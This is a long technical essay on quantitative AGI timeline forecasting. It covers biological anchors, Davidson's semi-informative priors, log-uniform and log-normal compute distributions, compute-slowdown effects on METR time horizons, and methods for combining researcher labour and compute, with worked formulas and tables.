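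Cotra's biological anchors treat a brain-sized model as something that developers have to train, and ask how much experience it would need. Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, moderated a written dialogue in which Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled how part of her model works:

training compute = FLOP per second to run the model × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

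The last factor depends on the horizon length, the time a system has to act before it finds out how well it did. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company can take months or years to give any. Cotra originally put most of her probability on medium and long horizons. Kokotajlo expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and a little on long ones. He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each.

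If a moment is one second, each part of his recipe comes to 10^14 seconds of experience. Training on 100 trillion examples that each lasted a million seconds would take 10^20 seconds. Two forecasters who agree about the brain can therefore differ by more than five orders of magnitude solely because they disagree about the kind of practice a system needs.

In the same dialogue, Cotra moved towards Kokotajlo's position. She now thought it was better to ask how many more jumps like the one from a GPT model to an improved version developers would need. This approach uses existing systems as the reference point instead of the brain, but the forecaster still has to guess the number of jumps.

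The forecaster Matthew Barnett made a similar guess in 2023. He centred his distribution for transformative AI near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He considered transformative AI a lower bar than automating all work. His earlier distribution peaked around 10^35 because it gave an upper bound for systems that learn by imitating people. A critic objected that developers would find more efficient ways to train, and considered four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 more reasonable than ten.

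Barnett replied that his own view was closer to the critic's than the published curve suggested. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have covered three orders of magnitude of effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. GPT-4's training took roughly 10^25 FLOP, so 10^32 FLOP was only about 2.3 such jumps beyond it.

Barnett's figure assumes 2023 algorithms, so a forecaster has to convert the compute of later training runs to its 2023 equivalent. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 would count as about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A log-normal distribution with Barnett's centre and spread puts about 7% of its probability below that level.

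### The dispute over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects to deriving any computing requirement for AGI from the brain. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Moore’s Law* page recounts his criticism of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had assumed that AGI would need about as much processing power as a human brain. One response is that Moravec overlooked training, and that a program running at 10^16 FLOP per second would take around 10^33 FLOP to train. Yudkowsky accepts this point but thinks the error is deeper.

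Yudkowsky compares computation to energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation very differently too. He thinks a prediction based on energy looks sillier than one based on computation only because people understand how the body turns food into energy but not how the brain turns computation into thought.

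In the dialogue that Habryka moderated, Cotra replied that forecasters who looked at compute have done better than the rest. She thinks nearly everyone who came close to predicting when AI would become interesting had used some version of this approach, and that Moravec's forecasts now look very good. Before seeing any evidence, one might have thought it equally likely that AI would become more capable as compute grew or that it would stay unimpressive despite abundant compute because researchers lacked some deep insight. She thinks events have strongly favoured the first possibility.

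This is a good answer to the energy analogy, because systems have become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and nothing similar has happened with watts. However, it supports only the choice of compute as an input, and gives no reason to accept the specific figures of 10^24, 10^33 or 10^41 FLOP. Kokotajlo accepted the compute-based approach but said he had lost much of his enthusiasm for the comparison with the brain.

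Another weakness of the evolutionary figure is that it may overstate the computation developers need. Natural selection acts only through survival and reproduction, so most of the computation in animals' nervous systems may have contributed little to the search for intelligence. Developers who rewarded a system for each correct step might need far less. If so, 10^41 FLOP would be a poor midpoint for the distribution, though it could still serve as a generous upper bound.

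How much the dispute matters depends on the distribution. A log-uniform forecast takes its lower and upper bounds from the biological anchors, so rejecting the anchors leaves those bounds unsupported. Davidson's beta-geometric forecast for compute doesn't need them. Deriving the first-trial probability from the record of other technologies makes it about a third lower than using the biological figures. Davidson included those figures mainly as a check, which provides little support if Yudkowsky is right.

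Ege Erdil, the third participant in the dialogue and then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, he would judge that a compute-based model had captured most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect AGI to take much longer. A forecaster can express the same doubt by mixing two distributions, one based on compute and one much wider. With equal weights, a 2% chance of AGI in the next doubling under the first distribution and almost none under the second would give a combined chance of about 1%. Each doubling that passed without AGI would shift some weight towards the wider distribution.

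## Turning a distribution over inputs into a distribution over dates

To turn a distribution over the compute or labour that AGI requires into a distribution over dates, a forecaster projects how fast that input will grow. AGI is more likely to arrive in a year when the input grows by a larger factor, because developers then cover more of the logarithmic axis. A forecaster with a fixed view of how hard AGI is can therefore give 2030 a much higher probability than 2050.

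### Probability per year

Let x(t) be the base-ten logarithm of the input at time t, and let f(x) be the probability density per order of magnitude at that level. Before any correction for failures, the probability of AGI by time t is the area under f up to x(t). Differentiating with respect to time gives the density over dates:

probability per year = f(x(t)) × dx/dt

The second factor is the input's growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year. If each order of magnitude holds 5% of the probability and the input grows fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year, each year holds 3.5% of the probability.

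That figure is the probability as judged before any work began. Someone who has reached year t without AGI divides by the probability that remains:

annual chance = f(x(t)) / [1 − F(x(t))] × dx/dt

F(x) is the probability that AGI requires no more than x. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year is roughly the chance of success per order of magnitude of input, given the failures so far, multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude the input grows that year. When the annual chance is small, halving the input's growth roughly halves that chance, whichever distribution the forecaster has chosen.

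The formula assumes smooth growth, but the size of the largest training run stays flat for months and then jumps. If we apply the calculation to the actual records, it assigns no probability to the months between them and a lump of probability to the day of each new one. Fitting a trend line removes the lumps, which makes little difference to a forecast over a decade but can badly distort one for next year.

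### Shapes under steady growth

If the input grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The distribution over dates then has the same shape as the distribution over the input's logarithm, but is measured in years instead of orders of magnitude.

A log-uniform distribution gives every year the same probability until the input reaches the ceiling. A log-normal distribution becomes a normal distribution over dates. Its standard deviation in years is its standard deviation in orders of magnitude divided by the input's annual growth in orders of magnitude, so a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude becomes 4.3 years with fivefold annual growth and 21 years with 1.4-fold annual growth. A Pareto distribution gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, while under a beta-geometric distribution that chance slowly falls.

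The next table applies these four distributions to compute, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run. Each distribution has an initial median of 10^31 FLOP for AGI, as in the earlier comparison of their shapes. That median is arbitrary, so the dates are only illustrative.

| Distribution | Next year, 5× growth | Next ten years, 5× growth | Median wait, 5× growth | Next year, 1.4× growth | Median wait, 1.4× growth |
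|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 4.2% | 80% | 7 years | 0.8% | 31 years |
| Log-uniform | 4.9% | 49% | 10 years | 1.0% | 49 years |
| Pareto | 4.7% | 38% | 14 years | 1.0% | 68 years |
| Beta-geometric | 4.3% | 31% | 22 years | 0.9% | 107 years |

The four give similar probabilities for next year but very different ones for the next ten years. Slowing the growth from fivefold to 1.4-fold makes every median wait 4.8 times as long, because inputs must still grow by the same factor.

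Counting single researcher-years produces a different shape. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI after R researcher-years is β/(β + R). If R grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, and T is the date when R reaches β, this becomes:

P(no AGI by t) = 1 / (1 + e^(g(t − T)))

This is a logistic curve, which concentrates probability around T. Half of the probability falls within 10.5 years of T if total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, and within 6 years if they grow by 21%. Davidson objects that someone deeply unsure about AGI has no grounds for thinking it much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

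The position of the spike also depends on β, which nobody knows well. Making β ten times larger moves T by 22 years at 11% growth. A forecaster unsure of β by a factor of ten should therefore be unsure of the date by decades, but any single choice of β produces a narrow forecast. After the spike, the annual chance of AGI settles at about 10%.

A uniform distribution over raw researcher-years is even more skewed toward late dates. Each year has 11% more probability than the year before, and half of the total falls in the last 6.6 years before the ceiling.

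### When growth speeds up or slows down

Faster growth in inputs concentrates the same probability in fewer years. Growing by seven orders of magnitude takes 35 years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and ten years at 0.7.

Slower growth in inputs stretches out the distribution over dates, and can give it a long tail that the distribution over inputs does not have. Suppose a field has accumulated ten times its current annual labour, and its workforce then stops growing. Doubling the total takes 10 years, and the next three doublings take 20, 40 and 80 years. A log-uniform distribution over inputs gives each doubling the same probability, so the probability per year halves with each one.

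If growth stops altogether, total researcher-years keep rising as long as anyone is working, but the record for the largest training run can stay the same forever. A forecast based only on that record would then give AGI no chance of arriving in any later year. Few people would believe that a lack of funding for bigger runs had made AGI impossible, since researchers would still be improving the algorithms. A forecast that extends past a plateau in compute therefore needs to use effective compute or a second input.

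### A worked example with researcher-years

Davidson's researcher-year forecast reduces to one short formula. His calendar-year version, with β at 299, gives a 299/(299 + n) chance of no AGI after n years, and a field growing at 4.3% a year gets the same forecast. A field growing at another rate goes through k times as many trials each year:

k = ln(1 + actual growth) / ln(1.043)

By 2020 the field has had 64 years of trials at this rate, equivalent to 64k calendar years. By the end of 2036 it will have had 80k. Given no AGI by 2020, the probability of AGI from 2021 to 2036 is therefore:

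1 − (299 + 64k)/(299 + 80k) = 16k / (299 + 80k)

| Annual growth in total researcher-years | k | Formula | Davidson's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11.0% | 11% |

At 11% growth, replacing 299 with 99 gives his result of 13% for a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, and replacing it with 999 gives his result of 3.3% for 1 in 1,000. His appendix has the wrong label on the table for a faster-growing comparison field. The heading gives typical growth as 4.3%, but the numbers fit the formula only with 8.6%.

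However large k becomes, the formula never gives more than 16/80, or 20%, which is also the answer from Laplace's rule. A field that has always grown quickly has more chances ahead of it, but it has also failed more often. Growth that changes in 2020 has a bigger effect. With k₁ for the past and k₂ for the future, the probability becomes:

16k₂ / (299 + 64k₁ + 16k₂)

If total researcher-years grew at 11% throughout, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8.0%. If growth rose to 21% after 2020, the chance would be 13.7%, and if it fell to 4.3%, the chance would be 3.4%. Growth before 2020 matters less. If it had been only 4.3%, followed by 11% afterwards, the chance would be 9.8%.

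Over longer periods, the forecast depends mostly on assumptions about future growth. If the total kept growing at 11%, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be 30% and the median date would be about 2205. If growth fell to 4.3% after 2036, the chance by 2100 would be 18% and the median date about 2454, with no change in the forecaster's view of how hard AGI is.

Davidson's forecast, which averages over several inputs, flattens in the same way. His central case gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which is roughly 0.5 percentage points a year until 2036 and less than 0.2 a year after that. He assumes that growth in the number of researchers slows after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising. Between 2036 and 2100, his high case goes from 18% to 35% and his low case from 1% to 5%.

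Davidson also calculated the probability that AGI would still not have arrived if the number of researchers grew steadily for 150 years and then stayed constant. The table gives these probabilities, and its first column counts calendar years of effort, not researcher-years.

| Years since the field began | 4.3% growth for 150 years, then none | 12.9% growth for 150 years, then none |
|---|---|---|
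| 150 | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 60% | 35% |
| 1,200 | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 32% |
| 1.2 million | 41% | 28% |

In the slower case, the total after 150 years is about 24 times the annual labour. A constant workforce would therefore need 24 years to double the total, 48 more to double it again, and another 96 for the third doubling. In more than a million years, it would complete only about 16 doublings, while a field growing at 4.3% a year would complete the same number in 257 years.

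Davidson welcomes this long tail, because his calendar-year forecast gives only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. But 41% seems hard to defend as a literal belief, because it implies that a large workforce could search for a million years and achieve no more than a growing one would in under 300. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to give some weight to calendar time, or to cap the amount of research AGI could need.

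### A worked example with compute

The log-uniform forecast for compute is simpler. Davidson's bounds are 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability set aside for requirements above the upper bound. Each order of magnitude between the bounds therefore started with a 4% probability, which had risen to 4.48% by 2020. A $100 million training run in 2036 would cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude, giving a 15% chance of AGI, and a $100 billion run would cover 6.3, giving a 28% chance.

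His main table gives 29% for the larger run, and his appendix gives 28%. He also put GPT-3 2.7 orders of magnitude above the floor instead of the correct 2.5, but fixing this hardly changes either result.

His other ways of using compute respond to spending in much the same way:

| Version of the compute forecast | $100 million run in 2036 | $100 billion run in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
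| Midpoint at evolution's compute, counting from 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Midpoint at a human lifetime's compute, counting from 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Chance per doubling derived from researcher-years | 7.0% | 13% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The higher budget covers 1.9 times as many orders of magnitude and raises each estimate by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The beta-geometric versions rise a little less because the chance per order of magnitude falls as failures accumulate. For the evolutionary version, the midpoint is 20 orders of magnitude above the start, so the formula gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

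The largest known training run of 2025 used 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, nearly all the growth that Davidson's conservative case projected by 2036. The calculation therefore needs a new starting point.

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, developers have covered 5.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude. That leaves 77.2% of the probability, and each remaining order of magnitude below the ceiling now has a 5.2% chance of bringing AGI. If the largest run grows fivefold in the next year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, the chance of AGI in that year is 0.70 × 5.2%, or 3.6%. If it grows only 1.4-fold, roughly what falling chip prices would allow on a flat budget, the chance is 0.8%.

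These figures illustrate the method and are not a considered forecast for next year. The calculation uses no information about current systems and depends on bounds that few people would defend as literal limits. The table shows the chance of AGI in the next year under other bounds, always with 20% of the initial probability above the ceiling.

| Floor | Ceiling | 5× growth | 1.4× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
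| 10^18 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^51 FLOP | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The floor makes almost no difference. If no probability lay above the ceiling, the floor would make none, because only the remaining distance to the ceiling would matter. The ceiling matters far more and is less well justified.

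Uncertainty about the current compute record matters little by comparison. If some developer has secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, the chance of AGI in the next year, with compute growing fivefold a year, rises from 3.6% to 3.8%. Switching to effective compute raises the chance more, to 6.1% if the bounds describe what AGI would take with 2025's algorithms and effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

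The chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 again depends mostly on how fast compute grows. If compute starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grows fivefold a year until the end of 2036, the chance is 36%. If it grows fivefold a year only until the end of 2030, then slows to the rate at which chips have recently become cheaper, the chance is 20%.

### The argument that AGI comes soon or much later

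Some forecasters conclude from this kind of calculation that AGI will arrive around 2030 or else probably much later. They argue that recent progress came from very rapid growth in compute and in the number of people working on AI, and that neither can keep growing this fast far into the 2030s because the money, electricity, chips and trained people would run out.

Better algorithms would not make up for the shortfall, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and each new idea is harder to find than the last. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then rises by three orders of magnitude, perhaps as much as it rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in about three years. If each grows 50% a year, the same rise takes eight and a half years. The annual chance of AGI would therefore be highest now and would fall sharply once growth slowed.

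The density formula supports the last step. A fall from fivefold to 1.49-fold growth cuts the orders of magnitude covered each year by three quarters, and the probability per year falls by the same proportion if f is flat. But this only compares one year with another. How likely AGI is to arrive before the slowdown, and how long it would take afterwards, depend on the distribution over the input.

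The table compares three beliefs about the compute AGI requires. In each case, the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. That figure then grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.49-fold a year after that.

| Belief about the requirement | AGI by the end of 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, 20% above | 14% | 9% | 77% |
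| Log-normal around 10^31 FLOP, standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Log-normal around 10^30 FLOP, standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude | 31% | 58% | 11% |

The log-uniform case fits the argument well. AGI has about a 3.6% chance of arriving in each year before the slowdown and a 0.9% chance in each of the ten years after it, and most of the probability lies beyond 2040. But the chance of "soon" is only 14%, so this case doesn't support treating the two outcomes as equally likely.

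The argument fails for a forecaster who thinks AGI needs only a few more orders of magnitude. That forecaster should expect AGI shortly after the slowdown if it doesn't come before, because ten years of better chips still add 1.7 orders of magnitude, which may be enough. Some people expect spending on compute to level off around 2030 but think AGI will probably arrive before 2040.

The slowdown may also be gradual. A training run takes months, and researchers can keep learning from a large stock of chips long after its growth has slowed. If AGI arrives a few years after developers first have enough compute for it, some of the probability from growth in inputs before 2030 should be assigned to the early 2030s. The annual chance of AGI then starts high and declines into a long tail, with no gap between "soon" and "much later".

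Other inputs would also reduce the fall. If the trials are calendar years, a slowdown in compute has no effect, and human researchers may keep joining the field after spending on chips levels off. AI systems that do research could even prevent the slowdown. The argument is strongest for someone who believes compute drives nearly all progress and has little idea how many orders of magnitude remain.

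### How a compute slowdown could delay AI agents

The argument also assumes that slower growth in compute would slow the growth of AI's abilities. Whitfill and colleagues modeled that link using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate.

They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

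Y = F(A · C)

They don't choose the function F in advance. The growth rate of Y is then the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by ε, the percentage rise in the horizon that comes from a 1% rise in compute. In their equation for algorithmic progress, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, this gives:

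growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Within the model, this is possible only if ε stayed constant, which means that F is a power law. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

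The causal claim comes from the model's assumptions. Two straight lines on a log plot cannot establish it on their own, since almost anything that grew steadily over those years would fit equally well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one of the model's predictions, that the horizon should rise as a power of training compute when the algorithms stay the same.

A single slope fits both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the largest models have somewhat shorter horizons than it predicts. The Llama models were run on METR's tasks, though with less care than METR normally takes, and the Qwen models' horizons were inferred from benchmark scores.

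One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest model was trained on little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating how much compute each model would have needed with the best balance between text and size. The single slope then explained 95% of the remaining variation instead of 91%. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

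The forecast uses the OpenAI spending projections that *The Information* reported in 2025, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. It assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards and that the compute a dollar buys keeps rising at the 2018–2025 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with continuing the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
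| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The harder milestones suffer longer delays because agents must cover more of the distance after the slowdown. If growth falls from g to s at time T, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at time M arrives late by:

delay = (M − T) × (g/s − 1)

If growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives two years late, and one due in 2032 arrives eight years late. The same slowdown adds little to a forecast that puts AGI just after 2028 on current trends, but it adds 24 years to a forecast of 2040.

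The levelling-off among the largest models would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They describe their main results as a lower bound on the delays if returns to compute diminish in this way, and an upper bound if returns increase.

The evidence for projections this long is thin. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their test decisive, and it cannot distinguish their model from any other in which ε is constant. Their figure of 3.5-fold annual progress in algorithms has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The spending projections come from one company and are uncertain.

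Progress since 2024 also fits the proportional rule poorly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half that of the seven-month trend. Under the rule, growth in OpenAI's research compute should have sped up to match, but rough estimates for 2024–2025 show no such jump. Better training methods may have raised the horizon without a matching rise in compute. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would cause shorter delays than the model predicts.

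The model also treats compute as the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human labour, assuming OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%, so staff growth offset very little of the slowdown. They did not model AI systems taking over the research, and the delays they project would no longer apply if those systems could improve algorithms quickly without more compute.

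## Combining labour and compute in one forecast

Labour and compute have both grown since 1956, but at very different speeds. Total researcher-years grow 11% a year, doubling about every six and a half years, while the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. A forecaster might therefore count 0.15 doublings a year or 2.3, depending on which input they think matters.

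Labour and compute both grew steadily while AI improved, so many ways of combining them fit the historical record about equally well, and it is hard to tell from the record which is right. They give different forecasts once one input slows down and the other doesn't.

### Averaging separate forecasts

Davidson averages his three forecasts for AGI by 2036: 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. He lowers the compute figure to 13% after considering half a virtual success instead of one, which makes the simple average about 8%. He weights the three equally because the researcher-year and compute versions use more information about AI but also rely on more speculative reasoning, and these differences roughly cancel out.

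The weights can't stay equal, because each year without AGI is evidence against any version that gave it a good chance of arriving that year. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two versions, one with a 50% chance of AGI each year and one with no chance. Over two years, the versions give AGI a 75% and a 0% chance, which average 37.5%. But if the forecaster averages the yearly chances with equal weights, the result is 25% each year, or 44% over two years. The two methods agree only if the weight on the first version falls to one third after a year without AGI.

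The general rule is:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the version gave to no AGI so far

Davidson's central case splits the compute forecast into several versions. Applying the formulas from earlier sections to his inputs gives roughly these figures, assuming that the largest training run of 2036 costs $1 billion:

| Version | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
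|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute, chance per doubling derived from researcher-years | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Compute, midpoint at a human lifetime's compute | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, midpoint at evolution's compute | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that Davidson reports and rounds to 8%. With the initial weights, it would be 7.6%. Updating the weights makes little difference here because the evolutionary version, which has the highest probability of AGI by 2036, gains weight from its late start.

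Updating matters more if some versions were confident that AGI would come early. Davidson's example uses calendar years as trials and gives equal initial weights to first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% if the weights stay fixed. Updating reduces the weight on 1 in 10 to about 7% by 2020 and the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.4%.

A forecast to 2100 needs new weights each year. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more the average depends on the most pessimistic versions, which gives the combined forecast a long tail.

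In the near term, the fastest-growing input has the most influence on the forecast. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI, the largest training run is still 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and compute then grows fivefold in a year. Davidson's central case would give about a 0.8% chance of AGI in that year. Nearly three quarters of that probability comes from the compute versions, although they have only about a quarter of the weight.

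Averaging also treats labour and compute as rival explanations, when AGI probably depends on both. If every AI researcher resigned but companies kept paying for larger training runs, the probability of AGI in the compute versions would stay the same. A forecaster who thinks the effect of each input depends on the other needs to combine the inputs rather than average the forecasts made from each.

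### An exchange rate

To compare the two inputs directly, Davidson defines X as the number of doublings of training compute that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years.

Suppose AI technology is proportional to R^a · C^b, where R is total researcher-years and C is the compute used in the largest training run. Doubling R multiplies technology by 2^a and doubling C multiplies it by 2^b, so X = a/b. (A note in the Open Philanthropy report prints this ratio upside down.)

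Davidson estimated X from the 44-fold efficiency gain on the ImageNet benchmark, which is about 5.5 doublings of efficiency for one doubling of researcher-years. Doubling efficiency lets developers do as much as doubling compute would, so X is also about 5.5. If the growth in researcher-years is not rounded to one doubling, X is 5.2.

Davidson thinks the method may underestimate X, because researchers also contribute in other ways, such as by inventing new architectures.

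A high X means that a doubling of labour is worth far more than a doubling of compute. This is consistent with the common view that compute has driven recent progress, because compute has grown much faster than labour. Fivefold growth in compute is 2.3 doublings a year, while 11% growth in researcher-years is 0.15 doublings, equivalent to about 0.8 doublings of compute. Compute therefore contributes nearly three times as much each year.

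Davidson used X only to convert the chance of AGI per doubling of researcher-years into a chance per doubling of compute. He then ran the forecast on compute alone instead of adding the two contributions together. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 per calendar year and a $100 million training run in 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13% if X is 1, 7% if X is 5 and 4.4% if X is 10.

An X of 1 is hard to reconcile with the fact that AGI did not arrive before 2020. Under the same formula, the chance of it arriving by then would have been 76%, compared with 39% if X were 5.

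Newer estimates of algorithmic progress raise X. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his later work, Davidson mentions an Epoch AI analysis in which efficiency on ImageNet doubled every ten months. Most recent estimates for language models are around threefold a year. The result also depends on how fast researcher-years have grown:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | X if researcher-years grow 11% a year | 21% a year | 40% a year |
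|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Doubling every ten months | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Threefold a year | 10.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The choice of column affects the forecast only if labour starts growing at a different rate from before. Otherwise, a forecaster who assumes faster growth in researcher-years gets a lower X but multiplies it by more doublings a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, labour contributes 1.6 doublings of compute a year, whichever growth rate the forecaster assumes.

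### Separating researchers from their experiments

Davidson's method gives researchers all the credit for better algorithms, although some of it belongs to the compute used in their experiments.

Let s be the number of doublings of efficiency that come from doubling total researcher-years, and e the number that come from doubling the compute used for experiments. Then:

growth of efficiency = s × growth of researcher-years + e × growth of experimental compute

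Doubling all compute now adds one doubling directly, through a larger training run, and e more doublings through better algorithms, so X becomes s/(1 + e).

Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, researcher-years grow 11%, and experimental compute grows fourfold, which is how fast OpenAI's total computing power grew from 2023 to 2025. The equation doesn't determine both s and e, so the forecaster has to choose one. The last column shows how fast effective compute would grow if growth in training compute and in experimental compute each slowed to 1.4-fold a year while labour kept growing at 11%.

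| e | s | X | Growth of effective compute after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.2-fold a year |
| 0.25 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 1.8-fold |

Before the slowdown, effective compute grows 15-fold a year in every row, so the rows fit the same history and give the same forecast as long as all the trends continue. After the slowdown, researchers alone would keep progress fairly fast in the first row, while progress in the last row depends entirely on compute.

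To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs evidence from times or companies in which labour and compute grew at different rates. Better measurements of past growth won't help if the inputs keep growing steadily. Without such evidence, it is sensible to run the forecast with several values of e.

### A single index

Near the end of his 2021 report, Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in a combination of labour and compute, but leaves the calculation for future research. Using total researcher-years for labour, the combination is:

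index = R^a · C^(1−a)

Its logarithm is a weighted average:

log(index) = a × log R + (1 − a) × log C

The forecaster can then use any of the distributions described earlier, replacing the logarithm of one input with the logarithm of the index. The weight a follows from the exchange rate X, since X = a/(1 − a). If X is 5.5, a is about 0.85. If researcher-years then grow 11% a year and compute grows fivefold a year, the index grows about 40% a year, or roughly 34 trials a year.

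Davidson left open how to set the first-trial probability. One way is to reuse his approach for researcher-years, choosing the probability so that a typical field has the same forecast as it would with calendar years. If the typical field's labour and compute both grow at 4.3% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 11%, assuming a $1 billion training run. If the typical field's compute grows at 30% a year instead, the chance is about 8%.

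The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because computers became cheaper for every science. But there is little reason to expect a field such as materials science to depend on computation as much as AI does. With the single index, forecasters don't have to choose between inputs, but comparable projects are harder to find.

Forecasters commonly use effective compute as the index. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of training compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency depends only on total researcher-years (R) and doubles X times each time R doubles, effective compute is proportional to C · R^X. This is Davidson's index raised to a power, which only changes the units on the log axis.

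A forecaster who measures efficiency directly doesn't need to count researchers to know how much effective compute has already grown. But the forecaster does have to consider researchers and experiments to predict how fast efficiency will grow next.

### When one input cannot replace the other

All these calculations assume that a doubling of compute is worth the same however much labour accompanies it. Davidson acknowledges this in a note, where he assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researcher-years and compute is 1. He says X isn't well defined otherwise, because it would depend on how much of each input people were using.

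The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often represent it with this formula, where L is labour, C is compute and σ is the elasticity:

output = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the product L^a · C^(1−a). If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what people can do with the other. When σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines output. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

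Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 with equal weights, so that output is also 1. If labour stays the same while compute grows, the results soon differ enormously:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the compute | Output with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, and almost all of that gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in compute. Further doublings of compute would add almost nothing, so they should no longer count as equal trials.

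In AI, this could matter within a few years. If compute grows fivefold a year and researcher-years grow 11%, the ratio of compute to researcher-years rises 4.5-fold a year and more than three-million-fold in a decade. A modest error in the elasticity would barely change next year's forecast but could make one for 2036 badly wrong.

The assumption is safer for some combinations than for others. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies training compute almost by definition, but it is harder to say how researchers and experiments combine to produce better algorithms. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips would have to wait longer for each experiment or choose their experiments more carefully.

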